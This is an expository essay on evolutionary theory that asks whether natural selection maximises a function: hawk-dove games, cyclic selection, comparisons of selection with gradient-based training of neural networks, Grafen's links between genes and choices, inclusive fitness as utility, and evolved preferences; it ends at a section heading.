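In Grafen's 2018 version of the hawk–dove game, each animal has a baseline of 5 offspring and competes for a resource that adds 2.5. Two doves share the resource, and a hawk takes all of it from a dove. When two hawks fight, the winner takes the resource and the loser has 5 fewer offspring. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk has on average 1.25 − 2.5h more offspring than a dove, so hawks spread until they make up half the population. Mean offspring number is 6.25 − 2.5h², which is highest when there are no hawks and falls to about 5.63 when half the animals are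 hawks.

So a population that starts with few hawks loses fitness all the way to equilibrium. It climbs the function h − h², which peaks at h = 0.5. This function correctly predicts where the population will stop, but its height doesn't measure how well the animals are doing.

### Selection that goes in circles

With two or more traits, there may be no function to climb. Suppose the selection gradient is

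β = (−a·z̄₂, a·z̄₁)

with a = 0.1 and G equal to the identity matrix. If the population starts at (1, 0), selection favours a higher trait 2. As trait 2 rises, selection begins to favour a lower trait 1. By the time the population reaches (0, 1), only trait 1 is under selection, and it continues to fall. Since β is always at right angles to the line from the origin to the mean, the population circles the origin in continuous time. In discrete generations, it takes about 63 generations to go round and spirals slowly outwards, because each step follows a straight line.

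These equations can describe a single species with two traits, where fitness is exp(a·z̄₁z₂ − a·z̄₂z₁). They can also describe two species, where z̄₁ is a trait of a host and z̄₂ is a trait of its parasite. The parasite does best when its trait matches the host's, and the host does best when it doesn't. The host evolves away from the parasite, the parasite follows, and the host then turns back.

In a genetic model of such a pair, *Host–parasite coevolution* finds that Fisher's theorem holds for each species. But selection on each species depends on how common the matching type is in the other. In the circling example, selection raises the host's log mean fitness at a rate of a²z̄₂², while the parasite's evolution lowers it at a rate of a²z̄₁². The host's fitness therefore rises in some parts of the cycle and falls in others.

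The population isn't climbing anything, because β isn't the gradient of any smooth function. If it were the gradient of some function V, the slope of V would be −a·z̄₂ along trait 1 and a·z̄₁ along trait 2. The first slope changes at the rate −a as trait 2 increases, and the second changes at the rate a as trait 1 increases. For any smooth function these two rates must be equal, because the order in which we take the two derivatives doesn't matter. Here they are equal only if a = 0, when there is no selection.

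The same test works for any number of traits. A single function has the selection gradients as its slopes only if

∂βᵢ/∂z̄ⱼ = ∂βⱼ/∂z̄ᵢ

for every pair of traits. If β varies smoothly and is defined for all trait values, the condition is also sufficient, and we can find V by adding up β along any path. Under Lande's assumptions the test always succeeds, because β is the gradient of log mean fitness.

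Some frequency-dependent selection still passes the test. If we change one sign, so that β = (−a·z̄₂, −a·z̄₁), the cross-derivatives are equal and the population climbs V = −a·z̄₁z̄₂. But Frank and Slatkin quote Fisher's objection to Wright that such a potential function "is not a general property of natural populations". Farzulla (2026), in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, likewise treats selection as gradient ascent only where fitness comes from a potential, and notes that frequency-dependent systems can cycle or behave chaotically.

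In all three cases below, G = 1 for each trait, the population moves 0.1 in a generation, and the additive genetic variance in relative fitness is 0.01. The last row is for one species with two traits, at a distance of 1 from the origin.

| Fitness of an individual | Change in log mean fitness per generation | Function the population climbs |
|---|---|---|
| exp(0.1z) | 0.01 | Log mean fitness |
| exp(0.1z − 0.3z̄) | −0.02 | 0.1z̄ |
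| exp(0.1z̄₁z₂ − 0.1z̄₂z₁) | Close to 0 | None |

The variance is the same in each row because it measures the length of the step. Baez (2021) proves a general version of this for populations of different types, where each type's fitness can be any continuous function of all the population sizes. Variance in fitness then determines how fast the mix of types changes, whether or not mean fitness rises.

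A locally equivalent utility is easier to find than V, because only the direction of its gradient matters. At any point on the circle, β·z, with β held at its current value, is one. But no single function works all the way round. The population would always be moving uphill on it, so the function would have to be higher at the starting point when the population returned than when it left, which is impossible. Preferences that ran in a circle like this would be intransitive, and no utility function could represent them.

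Over half a turn of the circle, however, the angle through which the population has turned is a valid utility function, because it increases in exactly the direction of β. A biologist who watched the population for 30 generations could fit this function to every step and would see no sign of its failure before generation 63.

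## How selection compares with gradient-based learning algorithms

When selection climbs a function, each generation's step has the same form as a step of the algorithms that train neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on a set of examples.

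Gradient descent calculates how the loss, L, changes with each weight and moves all the weights a short way downhill. If θ is the list of weights, then

Δθ = −η ∇L(θ)

where the learning rate, η, is a small number that the engineer chooses. Descending L is the same as ascending −L, so the minus sign makes no difference to the comparison with selection. Calculating the gradient from millions of examples is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimates are right on average but vary from batch to batch, which makes the path of the weights noisy.

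### The natural gradient

Gradient descent treats a change of 0.1 in any weight as the same distance. The natural gradient, which the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari introduced to machine learning, measures distance by how much a change alters a probability distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger when samples from two distributions are easier to tell apart. For two bell curves with the same variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Moving the mean by 1 mm gives a divergence of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.5 mm, but only 0.02 if it is 5 mm.

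Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, derives the natural gradient by finding the small change in a distribution's parameters that most increases expected fitness, J, for a given divergence. A small change δ produces a divergence of about ½δ·Fδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, so the best direction is F⁻¹∇J. For the mean of a normal distribution, F is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so F⁻¹ is the covariance matrix.

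*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) explains that selection on normally distributed traits follows the natural gradient of mean fitness. The paper considers types that breed true, so the covariance matrix in its equation is that of the traits themselves. The Breeder's Equation instead uses G, the additive genetic covariance matrix, so Lande's version of the equation is a natural-gradient step on log mean fitness if breeding values are normally distributed.

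| Method | Matrix that rescales the gradient | What determines the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The same number, η, in every direction | The engineer's choice |
| Natural gradient | Inverse of the Fisher information | The distribution whose parameters change |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the downward curvature | The shape of the function at the current point |
| Breeder's Equation | G | The inherited variation in the population |

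Newton's method jumps to where the peak would be if the function were exactly quadratic. Otwinowski and LaMont's model also has a link to this method. Suppose selection acts for a time t on a normally distributed population, without any new mutations. If C is the downward curvature of log fitness, the mean moves by

(P⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹ ∇m

For example, let the peak be 2 units away, with P = 1 and C = 0.05. The mean moves 0.095 units by t = 1, 1 unit by t = 20 and 1.8 units by t = 180, approaching the full Newton step of 2. But selection also reduces the variance, from 1 to 0.1 by t = 180.

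### One parent and one mutant

A much simpler model produces a gradient step without a population covariance matrix. Some writers on AI alignment have used this model to argue that natural selection is equivalent to SGD.

In the model, a parent has a genome x, a list of continuous numbers, and a fixed function f(x) gives its fitness. The parent divides into an exact copy and a mutant, x + u, where u is a small random change equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two becomes the next parent. The mutant's chance of becoming the next parent depends only on how much fitter it is than the copy, and never falls as this advantage rises. If the copy becomes the next parent, it divides again and produces a new mutant. A step is complete when a mutant becomes the next parent.

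For a very small mutation u, the mutant's advantage is u·∇f. The opposite mutation, −u, is equally likely to occur, but whichever of the two points uphill is more likely to take over the population, so completed steps point uphill on average. The mirror image of u on the other side of the gradient gives the same advantage as u, so the two are equally likely to take over, and their sideways movements cancel out. The average step therefore points exactly along the gradient, which makes it an unbiased gradient step.

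Let f be log fitness, m, and let the mutant's chance of winning be its share of the pair's total fitness. If mutations have variance σ² in every direction, the average completed step is ½σ²∇m, so half the mutation variance acts as the learning rate.

Each step is mostly noise, however. With the invented finch gradient of (−0.1, 0.3) and σ = 0.1, the average step is (−0.0005, 0.0015), while a typical mutation changes each number by about 0.1. Even with a constant gradient, the average uphill movement would take 4,000 completed steps to match the random spread. Halving the mutation size would make the straight-line approximation more accurate but raise this to 16,000 steps.

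Otwinowski and LaMont obtain a similar result for a population in which each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. In their model, a mutation with a small advantage s spreads with probability 2s, and a harmful one never spreads. If mutations are normally distributed with covariance matrix M, the average change per mutation is M∇f. M has the same role as G in the Breeder's Equation. The result does not require mutations to be equally likely in every direction.

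### What the proof assumes

The proof for one parent and one mutant makes six assumptions, none of which is wholly true of real organisms.

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The fitness function never changes. | If fitness depends on other organisms, the population may go in circles or settle into a stable mixture of types. Self-play, in which an AI system trains against versions of itself, is then a closer comparison than SGD. |
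| The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities. | DNA changes in discrete units, so neighbouring genomes differ in fitness but there is no exact gradient. |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction. | The average step is biased towards the directions in which mutations are larger or more common. |
| Mutations are infinitesimally small. | The mutant's advantage depends on the curvature of the fitness function as well as its slope. |
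| The population is a single parent or its two offspring. | Several mutants can compete at once. The proof still works if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. |
| Lineages do not exchange genes. | Offspring combine mutations from different parents, so the population no longer follows a single line of descent. |

A second version of the argument, which is only a sketch, drops the last two assumptions. The population can be any size and its members can exchange genes, as long as every gene can eventually mix with every other, which rules out a split into separate species. Mutations must also be small enough not to affect each other's chances of spreading. Each mutation that spreads then follows the gradient on average, and so does the sum of their effects.

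### The dispute over equivalence

SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient. Critics object that in this model the multiplier can depend on it. That happens under some forms of selection but not others. If the mutant's chance of winning is its share of the pair's fitness, the multiplier is ½σ² for any small mutation, like a constant learning rate. But if the fitter offspring always wins and mutations are normally distributed, the average step is about 0.8σ long whether the slope is steep or gentle, so the multiplier is smaller on steeper slopes.

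The noise in SGD also differs from the noise in selection. Suppose each training example pushes two weights either both up or both down, and these pushes cancel out over the whole data set. SGD will always move the two weights in the same direction, because every batch is an average of such examples. In the selection model, mutations to two numbers in the genome are uncorrelated, so one often rises while the other falls.

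A more general criticism is that the result follows from the symmetry of the model. Mutations have no preferred direction, and very small ones change fitness only through the slope of f, so the average step almost has to follow the gradient. Nearly any search that compares nearby points would also follow the gradient on average, yet such methods differ in their speed and in the solutions they find.

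Defenders of the comparison reply that they only mean to place selection in the wider family of stochastic gradient methods, many of which also adjust their step sizes. They add that correlated noise would appear if the environment varied. They also doubt that these details affect the main lesson they draw, that selecting organisms for achieving something need not produce organisms that want it.

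This reply implies that selection and gradient-based learning are not strictly equivalent, since equivalent algorithms would have the same step sizes and noise. The proof establishes the average direction of a step, but training also depends on the step size and the noise.

### Frank's force-metric-bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits selection and most training algorithms into a single formula:

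Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is usually the slope of performance, and the metric, M, is a matrix that rescales it. The bias, b, covers changes that do not come from the current slope, and ξ is noise that averages to zero.

Frank derives the formula from the Price equation. The covariance term gives Mf, the transmission term gives b, and Frank then adds ξ. Like the Price equation, the formula requires almost no assumptions, and Frank describes it as a notational partition of change. A single network has no population or covariance matrix, so Frank replaces M and f with other quantities, such as local curvature and an ordinary gradient.

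Writing the algorithms in the same notation makes their differences easier to see. Some training methods pull every weight towards zero to keep the network simple, and this pull is part of b. In biology, M is the variation the population happens to have, and strong selection reduces it in the directions where it is most useful. CMA-ES, an optimisation algorithm inspired by evolution, avoids this problem by maintaining enough variance to keep searching.

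The formula is so general that fitting it is no evidence that a process optimises anything, since b and ξ can account for any change that Mf does not. Grimmer makes a related criticism, calling the law "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use it to label the parts of an existing algorithm, but not to work out what kind of reproduction or mortality would produce that algorithm, or whether any could.

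### Vanchurin's covariant form

Multiplying the gradient by G already removes the effect of measuring a trait in different units. Vanchurin extends this to any smooth change of coordinates, such as replacing a length with its logarithm, and to genotypes as well as traits. An equation that keeps its form under all such changes is called covariant.

Vanchurin represents the discrete genome as a point in a continuous space, with a smooth map from genotypes to traits. He then chooses local coordinates and assumes that the population has the most random distribution possible for a given average and overall spread. This is a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. In any other coordinates, its covariance matrix is the inverse of the metric, the matrix that defines distance. Lande's equation then becomes steepest ascent on log fitness, with distance measured by this metric.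 But the argument assumes that the population is equally spread in all directions of the chosen metric, so the result is close to a definition.

Vanchurin also proposes identifying which learning algorithm evolution resembles by comparing the metric g with κ, the covariance matrix of the random fluctuations in the fitness gradient. In this scheme, SGD has a metric that does not depend on κ, natural gradient descent has g = κ, and some of the most popular training algorithms have a metric close to the square root of κ. Biologists have many estimates of genetic covariance, but nobody has measured κ. Measuring it would require following a population for many generations and separating the effects of selection from random changes.

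### Grimmer's lineage simulations

Grimmer works in the opposite direction to Frank, deriving algorithms from a model of evolution. The model describes a very large asexual population. In each generation, every genotype multiplies according to its fitness, and mutation then adds a variance of μ² in every direction. Since an individual's fitness does not depend on the others, we can divide the population into groups, let each evolve separately, and put them back together in proportion to how much each has grown. This gives exactly the same result as following the whole population.

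Suppose the genotypes in one group have a narrow normal distribution with covariance matrix V. In one generation, the group's mean moves by about V∇m and its covariance matrix grows to about V + μ²I. After enough generations, the group is too spread out for this approximation. Grimmer therefore keeps following a randomly chosen part of it, with a smaller covariance matrix, V′. The random choice also shifts the mean, which adds noise with a covariance matrix of

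μ²I − (V′ − V)

In one dimension, let V = 0.04 and μ² = 0.01. Keeping the group's variance at 0.04 adds noise with variance 0.01, and reducing it to 0.03 adds noise with variance 0.02. Letting it grow to 0.05, the fastest it can grow, adds no noise.

V acts as the learning rate. Grimmer shows that an algorithm with steps of V∇m faithfully simulates such a lineage if it adds exactly this noise, keeps V small compared with the curvature of log fitness, and does not use the gradient at the current point to set V. SGD meets these conditions once the noise is added, as do many approximations of Newton's method and the natural gradient. The fitness function may also vary randomly between generations, for example with droughts. This variation can shift several traits at once, as a batch of examples in SGD can shift several parameters, so this model can include the correlated noise that the one-parent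 model lacks.

Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms for training neural networks, needs changes to qualify as an analogue of natural selection. It has momentum, so it keeps moving in the average direction of past gradients even where the current gradient is zero, whereas a lineage can only drift at random where fitness is flat. Adam also uses the current gradient to set its step size.

Grimmer's version of Adam sets the step size from earlier gradients only, and replaces momentum with extra variance along the direction of past movement. A lineage then climbs faster if the slope still runs in that direction, but gets no push if the slope has disappeared. On a standard test function shaped like a narrow, curving ridge, both versions of Adam reached the peak, while noisy gradient ascent mostly wandered. Frank's formula already covers the original Adam by treating momentum as bias. This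 supports Grimmer's complaint that the formula does not separate algorithms that evolution could carry out from those it could not.

These results do not cover finches or humans, because sexual reproduction would mix the groups. Even for asexual organisms, the algorithm depends on how we choose the groups. If we follow one individual at a time, V is always zero and each lineage changes at random, with no gradient. Selection then appears only in the weight each lineage gets when we recombine the lineages into a population. With other groups, the same population can look like SGD or a version of Newton's method. Vanchurin's question of which algorithm evolution uses may therefore have no single answer.

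### What the update rules leave out

These results all compare rules for changing a list of numbers. For organisms, the list describes what they inherit, which only partly determines their behaviour. Frank illustrates this with a simplified version of a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 ones and zeros, and only one string is successful. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching it, so at first there is almost no advantage for selection to favour.

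Each individual inherits a string, tries random changes to it during its lifetime, and leaves more offspring if it finds the target string. Its offspring inherit the original string, not the changed one. But a string that starts closer to the target is more likely to reach it, so learning creates a fitness gradient for selection to climb. The update rule describes how the inherited strings change over generations, and learning affects that change only through the number of offspring each individual leaves.

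Selection also acts on an animal's desires only through their effect on fitness, so if two motives would lead a finch to the same seeds, selection favours neither. Similarly, two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same training loss, even if they would pursue different goals elsewhere. So even if selection and SGD matched exactly, that would not show what goals either process produces, or whether it produces any.

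## What the local gradient shows about an agent's utility

A biologist who has measured G and the change in a population's average traits over one generation can calculate the slope of log fitness. A locally equivalent utility function has to match only the direction of that slope, so the biologist can infer something about the function from the change, but most of it remains undetermined. Whether the function describes individual animals at all is a separate question.

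### What one response identifies

If the population has genetic variance in every direction, G has an inverse, and the Breeder's Equation gives the selection gradient as

β = G⁻¹Δz̄

With the rough G matrix for the finches and the invented gradient of (−0.1, 0.3), bills became 0.078 mm longer and 0.130 mm deeper. Multiplying these changes by G⁻¹ shows that long bills were a slight disadvantage, and that bills grew longer only because genes for depth also add length. Someone who looked only at the change in length would wrongly infer that long bills were an advantage. The calculation is sensitive to error because the two traits are so closely correlated. Rounding the change in length to 0.08 mm shrinks the estimated slope for length from −0.10 to −0.06.

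When β is close to the gradient of log fitness at the mean, it gives the direction of the gradient of U but not its length. With a single trait, the response therefore shows only whether U rises or falls as the trait increases.

The response doesn't even show whether U rises or falls along a direction in which G has no variance. In the earlier example of two traits with a genetic correlation of exactly 1, selection gradients of (3, −2.5) and (−1, 1.5) would produce the same response. So U increases when both traits rise together, but we can't tell whether U is higher for an animal with a high trait 1 and a low trait 2 or for one with the reverse.

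### Two utility functions with the same slope

Even a perfectly measured gradient gives little information about U away from the current mean. The functions U = z and U = z − z²/2 both have a slope of 1 at z = 0. If log mean fitness equals one of them, the mean starts at 0 and G stays at 0.1, then each generation the mean rises by 0.1 under U = z, but under U = z − z²/2, which peaks at z = 1, it covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the peak.

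| Generation | Mean if U = z | Mean if U = z − z²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 0.99 |

The predictions for the first generation are identical, so we cannot distinguish the functions from one response. We could with ten generations of data if G and the environment stayed the same. But a changing environment can produce the same data as a curved function. Suppose log mean fitness is always a straight line, with a slope that starts at 1 and falls by 10% each generation because a food source is running out. The mean then passes through exactly the values in the last column, although there is no peak.

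### Four claims about maximisation

These functions describe which average traits selection moves a population towards. An agent's utility function ranks the options open to one individual, and we need an argument to get from one to the other. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch separates four claims biologists make when they write that selection maximises fitness.

| | At equilibrium | During change |
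|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness of the population | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. | Selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness. |
| Fitness of individuals | A population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it. | Selection reliably moves a population towards the point where every organism has that phenotype. |

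The Breeder's Equation by itself implies none of these claims, since it predicts only how average traits change. With Lande's further assumptions, it supports the claim about change in mean fitness. It does not support the claim about mean fitness at equilibrium, because a population with no genetic variance in some direction can stop short of the peak. Only the two claims about individuals resemble an economist's account of choice, and the equation includes no options for an individual to choose from.

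Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of the four claims entails another, which would mean that the other three can't supply what is missing. Birch uses sickle-cell anaemia as an example. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant have a fitness of 1, people with no copies 0.9 and people with two copies 0.2. If people mate at random, selection brings the variant to a frequency of one in nine. Mean fitness is then 0.91, the highest it can be, yet only about 20% of people are born with the fittest phenotype. About 79% have no protection from malaria, and about 1% have sickle-cell anaemia.

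The hawk–dove game shows the opposite mismatch. At its Nash equilibrium, where no animal could do better by switching strategy, mean fitness is lower than it would be in a population of doves. The claim about individuals at equilibrium can be true even where mean fitness is at a minimum, which Birch regards as the claim's main attraction.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein defended that claim against the sickle-cell case by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. The streetcar may make many temporary stops that depend on genetic details, such as the stable mixture of sickle-cell genotypes, but its final stop is a Nash equilibrium. A mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia, for example, would move the population on from that mixture. Birch accepts the argument but points out that it requires the right mutations to occur and the environment to stay the same long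 enough for them to spread, which theory cannot establish.

### Grafen's links between genes and choices

In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, Grafen (2002) tries to connect genes and choices without relying on mutation. One half of the argument is the Price equation, applied to gene frequencies. The other is an optimisation problem of the kind economists use, with a set of options, X, and a quantity to maximise. Here that quantity is the expected number of successful gametes (eggs or sperm that produce offspring) relative to the population average.

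For a finch, X might contain different rules for when to give up on a hard seed. A rule can depend on cues, so the finch might give up after 5 seconds in a wet year and after 15 in a dry one. Grafen then proves four links between how well individuals solve this problem and what happens to their genes.

| Individuals | Gene frequencies |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses a best option in X. | No change is expected, and no option in X would spread if it were introduced. |
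| Everyone does equally well, but X contains something better. | No change is expected, but some option in X would spread if it were introduced. |
| Some individuals do better than others. | The expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the fitness that individuals attain. |

The fourth link runs from genes to individuals. If no change is expected in any possible gene, and no option in X would spread, then every individual is using a best option. Individuals then behave as if they were following a statistician's advice on how to decide under uncertainty.

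The proofs allow any number of genes, interacting in any way, but they depend on other assumptions:

- Parents pass on their genes without mutation or bias.
- An individual's success depends on its own phenotype and on chance, and not on the phenotypes of others. This rules out social behaviour and frequency-dependent selection.
- Swapping the luck and local surroundings of any two individuals would not change the probabilities. Everyone therefore faces the same problem, which lets Grafen replace a whole population with a single decision-maker.
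- Generations are separate. For most of the links, the population must also be infinite, or else everyone must have the same phenotype.

Grafen admits that the links may look like weak truisms to anyone who already thinks of selection as an optimiser. Their purpose is to derive that view from genetics instead of assuming it.

### Criticisms of the links

Birch's main objection is that the links concern a point where no gene is expected to change in frequency and no available option would spread, which is different from a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium but not at such a point, because complete malaria protection would spread if someone could inherit it reliably.

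Conversely, a population can be at such a point without being stable. Suppose everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell variant. Everyone has the best phenotype and nothing is under selection, so the conditions of the first and fourth links hold. But after a generation of random mating, a quarter of the children have no copies and a quarter have two. Half the population now lacks the best phenotype, and selection begins to change the gene frequencies.

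Grafen pointed out such cases from the start. He replied in his 2002 paper that selection designs organisms by changing gene frequencies, so an account of design can leave out how genes pair up in offspring. This is a reasonable way to define selection's contribution, but it gives up the conclusion readers probably wanted, that organisms end up with the best phenotypes and keep them.

The links about populations that are still changing have a similar gap. Birch notes that they also hold when strategies replace each other in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, so they give no reason to expect a population to get closer to the best option. Grafen wrote in 2008 that any such conclusion would need further assumptions about how the population changes.

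The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte make a related point about the phrase "any possible gene". Grafen allows hypothetical genes, defined by assigning numbers to individuals, so whenever individuals differ in fitness, some hypothetical gene covaries with it, even if no real gene does. Okasha and Paternotte still think the links are useful for testing which measures should count as fitness.

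Birch is more sympathetic to Grafen in a later article. He treats Grafen's omission of mutation as deliberate, and accepts that individuals maximise fitness at equilibrium, in Grafen's unusual sense of the word. Whether populations tend to reach such equilibria remains open.

Ecologists often predict behaviour by working out what would maximise fitness, although no general theorem justifies this method. Birch describes it as a bet that the genetic details won't matter. The method has often been a good source of hypotheses, but a hypothesis doesn't count as knowledge until someone has checked the genetics of the trait. We can also reason backwards from behaviour. If finches do give up on seeds at the best moment, the special conditions that allow selection to optimise a trait were probably met in their past, and biologists can look for evidence of them.

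### Inclusive fitness as a utility function

Social behaviour complicates the choice of utility function, because an animal's number of offspring depends partly on what others do for it. Grafen points out that the Price equation records outcomes after the event and doesn't distinguish between what an animal controls and what happens to it. For example, an animal would benefit if its sisters were more generous, but it can't choose how generous they are.

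Hamilton's 1964 solution was inclusive fitness, which credits an animal with its effects on relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) test inclusive fitness as a utility function. In their model, animals meet in pairs. Altruists give their partner b extra offspring and have c fewer themselves, while selfish animals do nothing. Relatedness, r, is the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish animal's partner is one.

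An altruist loses c but meets other altruists more often, which is worth rb on average. Altruism therefore spreads when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Okasha and Martens ask which utility function would lead two rational players to choose altruism under the same condition. The table below uses b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, so altruism spreads.

| Utility function | Both help | Only you help | Only your partner helps | Neither helps | Gain from helping |
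|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own offspring | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Own offspring plus r times partner's | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hamilton's original definition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grafen's 1979 function | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A player that cares only about its own offspring refuses to help, so that utility function gives the wrong prediction, while the other three give the right one. Hamilton's definition counts only the effects of the player's own action. Grafen's 1979 function gives weight 1 − r to the player's actual payoff and weight r to the payoff it would receive if its partner had made the same choice.

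Okasha and Martens warn that inclusive fitness is therefore not the only quantity these animals could be maximising. Selection acts on the gain from helping, which is 0.5 under all three functions. The functions differ only in how much a partner's help is worth, which is 2.5 to a player's utility under inclusive fitness, 1.5 under Grafen's function and nothing under Hamilton's definition. We can't tell from the player's choices which figure is right, because the player doesn't control what its partner does.

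### Beyond the simplest game

So far, the benefit of help has not depended on whether the other animal also helps. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, considers a game in which it does. Two animals gain 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L and nothing if they choose differently. When r = 1/4, H spreads once more than 22% of the population plays it. A player maximising inclusive fitness would choose H only if its partner's chance of doing so were above 33%, whatever the value of r. If the player instead maximised Grafen's 1979 function, the threshold would be 22%, the same as for selection. Paternotte proves that this function gives the right answer in every game with two players and two actions.

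Paternotte's objection is that a utility function found by studying particular games may not work in others. The evidence is a game with three types, whose payoffs are:

| | Partner is A | Partner is B | Partner is S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (two copies of a gene for cooperation) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B (one copy) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| S (no copies) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

According to Paternotte, Grafen's function fails here because it always makes A a best response to A, whereas whether A is evolutionarily stable depends on r.

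The example doesn't support this conclusion. Paternotte's formulas make A types the fittest once the gene's frequency passes a threshold that depends on r but is never more than 50%. A population consisting almost entirely of A types is therefore stable at any relatedness, as Grafen's function predicts. The function also matches the formulas at other frequencies. With r = 1/4 and a gene frequency of 0.4, both give fitnesses of 2.2 for A, 1.85 for B and 2 for S.

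The match depends on the payoffs changing by equal steps with the number of copies the partner has. If the steps were unequal, relatedness would not be enough to calculate the fitnesses, and Grafen's function could fail. So Paternotte's warning still stands, even though this game does not illustrate it. A function that works in one class of games may fail in another, and the method provides no guidance on which function to try instead.

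The alternative that Paternotte defends starts from a general version of Hamilton's rule, rB > C, where B and C are the slopes of the plane that best fits an animal's fitness against its partner's genes and its own. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* likewise shows that we can rewrite any symmetric game so that costs and benefits add together, without changing how selection acts, but the payoffs then depend on how common each type is.

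For example, let b = 3, c = 1 and r = 1/4, and suppose that two altruists who meet each gain an extra 0.5. When 20% of the population are altruists, B is 3.16 and C is 0.84, so rB is less than C and altruism declines. When 60% are altruists, B is 3.28 and C is 0.72, so rB is greater than C and altruism spreads.

Okasha objects that B and C can't be part of an individual's goal because they aren't under its control. Paternotte replies that r is also a statistic of the population, and nobody objects to including it. Economists also accept utility functions that have weights the agent doesn't choose, or that include regret over what the agent might have had. This answers the objection about control, but the rewritten utility, like a locally equivalent utility, describes selection at the population's current state and has to be recalculated whenever the population changes.

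### Which preferences would evolve

In all these models, strategies evolve and the modeller then looks for a utility function that fits them. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews models in which the preferences themselves are inherited. Individuals choose whatever they prefer, and how many offspring they have as a result determines which preferences spread.

It might seem that a preference for maximising one's own fitness would always win. Alger shows that it can lose if individuals can see each other's preferences. Suppose two people fish in the same lake, and someone who makes an effort of x while the other makes an effort of y has a fitness of

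w = (10 − y/2)x − x²

Two fitness-maximisers each make an effort of 4 and have a fitness of 16. Suppose a spiteful person replaces one of them and chooses their effort to maximise their own fitness minus half of the other's. The spiteful person fishes harder, at 4.52, and the fitness-maximiser responds by cutting back to 3.87. The spiteful person's fitness is then 16.02, so spite can invade. In this game, the stable preference puts a weight of −0.2 on the other person's fitness. In games where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, the stable weight is positive.

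When preferences are hidden, spite can't influence the other person in this way. If individuals also meet at random, fitness-maximisers resist invasion. If they tend to meet relatives, the preference that resists invasion is one Alger calls *Homo moralis*, because it resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When that imagined case has a weight of r, this preference is the same as Grafen's 1979 function. The result holds for pairs of individuals and any continuous fitness function, as long as the set of strategies is closed and bounded and has no gaps. This partly answers Paternotte, since it covers far more than two actions.

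But the theorem shows only that *Homo moralis* is evolutionarily stable against preferences that would lead to different behaviour. Alger calls preferences that lead to the same behaviour "behavioural alikes", and selection cannot remove them.

### The same slope with a different curvature

In larger groups, even this function can fail. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, model a population divided into many small patches, with some offspring migrating between them. They call a strategy uninvadable if every mutant strategy eventually dies out against it. They then ask whether individuals using such a strategy would appear to be maximising one of two goals:

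- their own fitness plus r times the fitness of their neighbours
- their own fitness averaged over imagined cases in which some neighbours copy them, which is a version of Grafen's function for groups.

If a strategy varies continuously, as effort does, a small change from an uninvadable value has no first-order effect on inclusive fitness. Both goals lead to this same condition. If biologists could measure only slopes, their measurements would be consistent with the animals maximising either goal.

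A zero slope can mark a minimum as well as a maximum, so the curvature also matters. Lehmann and colleagues analyse an example with two adults per patch, where each individual's goal is to maximise their own fitness plus r times their neighbour's. When many offspring migrate, individuals with this goal would choose the uninvadable strategy. When few migrate, there are parameter values for which a strategy resists every mutant, although an individual with this goal would do better by abandoning it. For other values, individuals would keep to a strategy that mutants can invade.

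The mismatch arises because a mutant's success depends on how its descendants fare over many generations, and on how often two or more of them share a patch. A single number for relatedness doesn't capture all of this. The goal based on imagined copying uses more of it, and fails only if the strategy changes how closely neighbours are related.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that no simple goal works in general. When selection is weak, they find a goal that works, although it is more complicated than inclusive fitness. Individuals then behave as if they cared about their own payoff, the payoff everyone in the group would receive if all acted as they do, and how much more they receive than their neighbours.

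## Whether log fitness is the right utility for risky choices

Expected offspring, W, and its logarithm have the same direction of steepest ascent, so a population's response to selection can't show which works better as a utility function. We can compare them using gambles, because the two functions sometimes favour different options.

Suppose an animal can either have 2.2 offspring for certain or take an even chance of 1 or 4. The gamble yields more offspring on average, 2.5, but the certain option has the higher expected logarithm, 0.79 against 0.69. The gamble has the same expected logarithm as a certain 2 offspring, because 2 is its geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 4.

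Which choice leaves more descendants depends on something missing from both calculations: whether the animals that gamble all have the same luck.

### Shared and independent risk

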